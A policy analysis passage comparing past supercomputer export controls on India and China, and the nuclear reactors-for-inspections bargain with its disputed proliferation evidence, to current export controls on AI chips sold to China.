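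In 1996, after Washington relaxed the controls, Cray returned to India. According to Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, the weather centre reportedly planned to buy a new Cray after testing its software on three Indian machines. An engineer who had left Param's developer for Cray's owner said Param had given inexact results, but the developer's head disputed this. Even India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own computer, wanted a Cray for high-speed jobs. Param's developer also lost several key engineers to Cray's owner.

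This is some of the best evidence that graded access can weaken a domestic programme, since American machines drew customers and staff away from Param. But a former Param scientist warned that India would neglect its own computers and that Washington would then refuse to sell it the next generation. The memory of being refused gave the government a reason to keep funding the work, and it did. In Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer*, an Indian official puts a later model at about 500,000 MTOPS, well above the American limit of 2002, and says US export controls were "at the top of our mind".

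China imported American computers while developing its own. Its purchases of American computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) rose from 23 in 1996 to 123 in 1997. Foreign companies dominated the market, and China had almost no commercial supercomputer industry, but state institutions kept using American technology to build two series of supercomputers, Galaxy and Dawning.

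In 2010 a Chinese supercomputer with Intel and Nvidia chips became the fastest in the world. Washington blocked Intel chips for several Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015, and the next year China took first place with a machine that used Chinese processors. Chinese engineers had started designing that family of processors years before the ban, so the ban can't have started the effort, though it may have sped it up. Access to American chips had not led China to stop making its own. China might have spent more on its own chips without that access, but no comparable country shows how much more.

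### How well computers compare with AI chips

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, argue that computer controls can work only if important security problems require powerful computers, countries of concern are able to use such computers for those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible.

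AI chips fit the first condition better than the computers of the 1990s did. The Energy Department judged that personal computers were good enough to design a simple nuclear weapon, but nobody can train a leading AI model on a few personal computers. China clearly meets the second condition.

The older controls failed on the third condition. Johnston explains that they worked until the mid to late 1980s because supercomputers were large, rare and dependent on the manufacturer's support. Cheap processors then removed all three advantages. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips, which makes them harder to track than early Crays, but still only a few companies can make the best ones. There were also few suppliers in the 1990s, when American firms dominated sales and their main Japanese and German competitors faced similar controls.

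Supercomputers and AI chips both age quickly. By 1993 Cray could not find another buyer for India's undelivered supercomputer, which it had finished only three years earlier. But an old AI chip keeps more of its value because a developer can add it to a large cluster.

AI chip sales to China involve far more money than the earlier computer trade did. In fiscal year 2004, all licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China totalled about $35 million, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Nvidia's H20 sales to China twenty years later were worth more than 300 times as much. Sales on that scale give companies a much stronger reason to lobby for access, and could also give Washington more to bargain with.

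### Reactors and fuel in return for inspections

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed international cooperation on civil nuclear technology in 1953 under the name "Atoms for Peace". The NPT later made this cooperation part of a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they can get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

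Suppliers have graded nuclear assistance by how useful it would be for making a bomb. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with about 3 to 5 percent. A practical warhead needs at least 80 percent, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. The same kind of centrifuge can produce either level of enrichment, so suppliers have sold reactors and fuel much more readily than enrichment plants.

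A country that has a reactor but can't enrich uranium has to keep buying fuel, and its supplier can refuse the next delivery. In this respect it is somewhat like a company that rents chips. An enrichment plant is more like a chip factory, because either would let the buyer do without the supplier.

### Whether civil nuclear aid spread weapons

Researchers disagree about whether this bargain has worked. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) uses data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000 to examine why suppliers offer help. A second quantitative study, Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), finds that countries that receive civil help become more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them, even when the help seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. For example, the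 plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studies a narrower kind of help that he calls "sensitive" assistance. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* defines this as state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material or plants for making such material. Using new data on these transfers, Kroenig finds they are an important cause of the spread of nuclear weapons. He also finds that countries better able to build weapons are more likely to do so, whether their ability comes from foreign help or their own industry.

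Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes the link between nuclear power and weapons. Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a country technically more capable of building a bomb, but argues that it also attracts attention, so other governments are more likely to discover a secret weapons programme and apply pressure. Sanctions also hurt more, because the country could lose its foreign fuel and equipment. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons.

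These studies reach conflicting results partly because they measure different things. A country can sign a training agreement without building a power reactor, and it can receive a weapon design without a civil programme. Fuhrmann's result could therefore hold for agreements and Miller's for energy programmes.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civil nuclear help, so such help and weapons programmes can go together even if the help changes nothing. Researchers can adjust for factors such as hostile neighbours, but not for a leader's private intentions. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so judging one or two of them differently can noticeably change a statistical result.

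Civil nuclear help could also raise the risk considerably without making weapons programmes common. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it doubles a country's chance of starting a programme from 0.25 to 0.5 percent a year. Over 40 years the chance would rise from about 10 to 18 percent, so more than four in five recipients would still not have started one. Fuhrmann could therefore be right that help increases the risk, and Miller right that weapons programmes rarely follow.

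The nuclear studies support different sides of the argument about access to AI. For a state deciding whether to build nuclear weapons, Fuhrmann and Kroenig emphasise that help raises its chance of success, while Miller emphasises what it would lose if the supplier cut it off. Kroenig's evidence counts especially against selling China the machines for making advanced chips, the closest equivalent to an enrichment plant.

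### The fuel guarantee that Iran refused

In August 2005 Britain, France and Germany offered Iran guaranteed fuel for its power reactors, with a reserve stored in another country, if it gave up enriching uranium. Iran rejected the offer within days.

Iran had some reason to distrust foreign suppliers. In the 1970s it lent about $1 billion to Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and took a stake in it, but received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. But Iran had kept an enrichment plant secret until opponents of the government revealed it in 2002. A government that wanted the option of building a bomb would have refused the guarantee even if it had trusted the suppliers. China's refusal of the H200 is hard to interpret for the same reason.

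Iran accepted fuel from Russia for its reactor at Bushehr and continued to enrich uranium at home, which it could do because the Russian supply did not depend on ending enrichment. Withholding centrifuge technology had not prevented the enrichment programme either, since Iran got it from the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan.

The United Arab Emirates took the opposite course in 2009, when it promised the United States not to enrich uranium and received nuclear cooperation in return. But it had no enrichment programme to give up, so its promise was much easier to make than the one Europe wanted from Iran.

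### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear material is easier to inspect than computing. Inspectors can weigh uranium and test how enriched it is, and high enrichment is itself a warning, whereas a chip looks the same whether it is running a shopping site or training a dangerous model. The IAEA's benchmark quantities are 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Even so, Roberts warns in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that inspections can't be relied on to bring a quick enough response when a country diverts material to weapons. Governments also disagree about how to treat countries that may have broken the rules.

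Reactors last for decades but need new fuel every year or two. Chips need no fuel, so refusing to sell a country more of them takes longer to have much effect. But more countries can supply reactors than the best AI chips, and a reactor buyer that falls out with the United States can turn to Russia. The United States therefore needs the cooperation of fewer governments to restrict chips.

The commercial stakes also differ. Most countries can give up nuclear weapons and still have all the electricity they want, but a limit on training large AI models would restrict products that Chinese companies want to sell as well as ones that China's army might use.

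The nuclear bargain was mainly for countries that were not competing with the United States for military leadership. The NPT let the Soviet Union and China keep their weapons, and nobody expected an offer of reactors to make them disarm. The United States and the Soviet Union instead negotiated limits on both their arsenals, and each could check the other's compliance largely with its own satellites. China's position in AI is closer to the Soviet Union's than to Iran's, since it already has a large programme and would probably want American companies to accept limits too.
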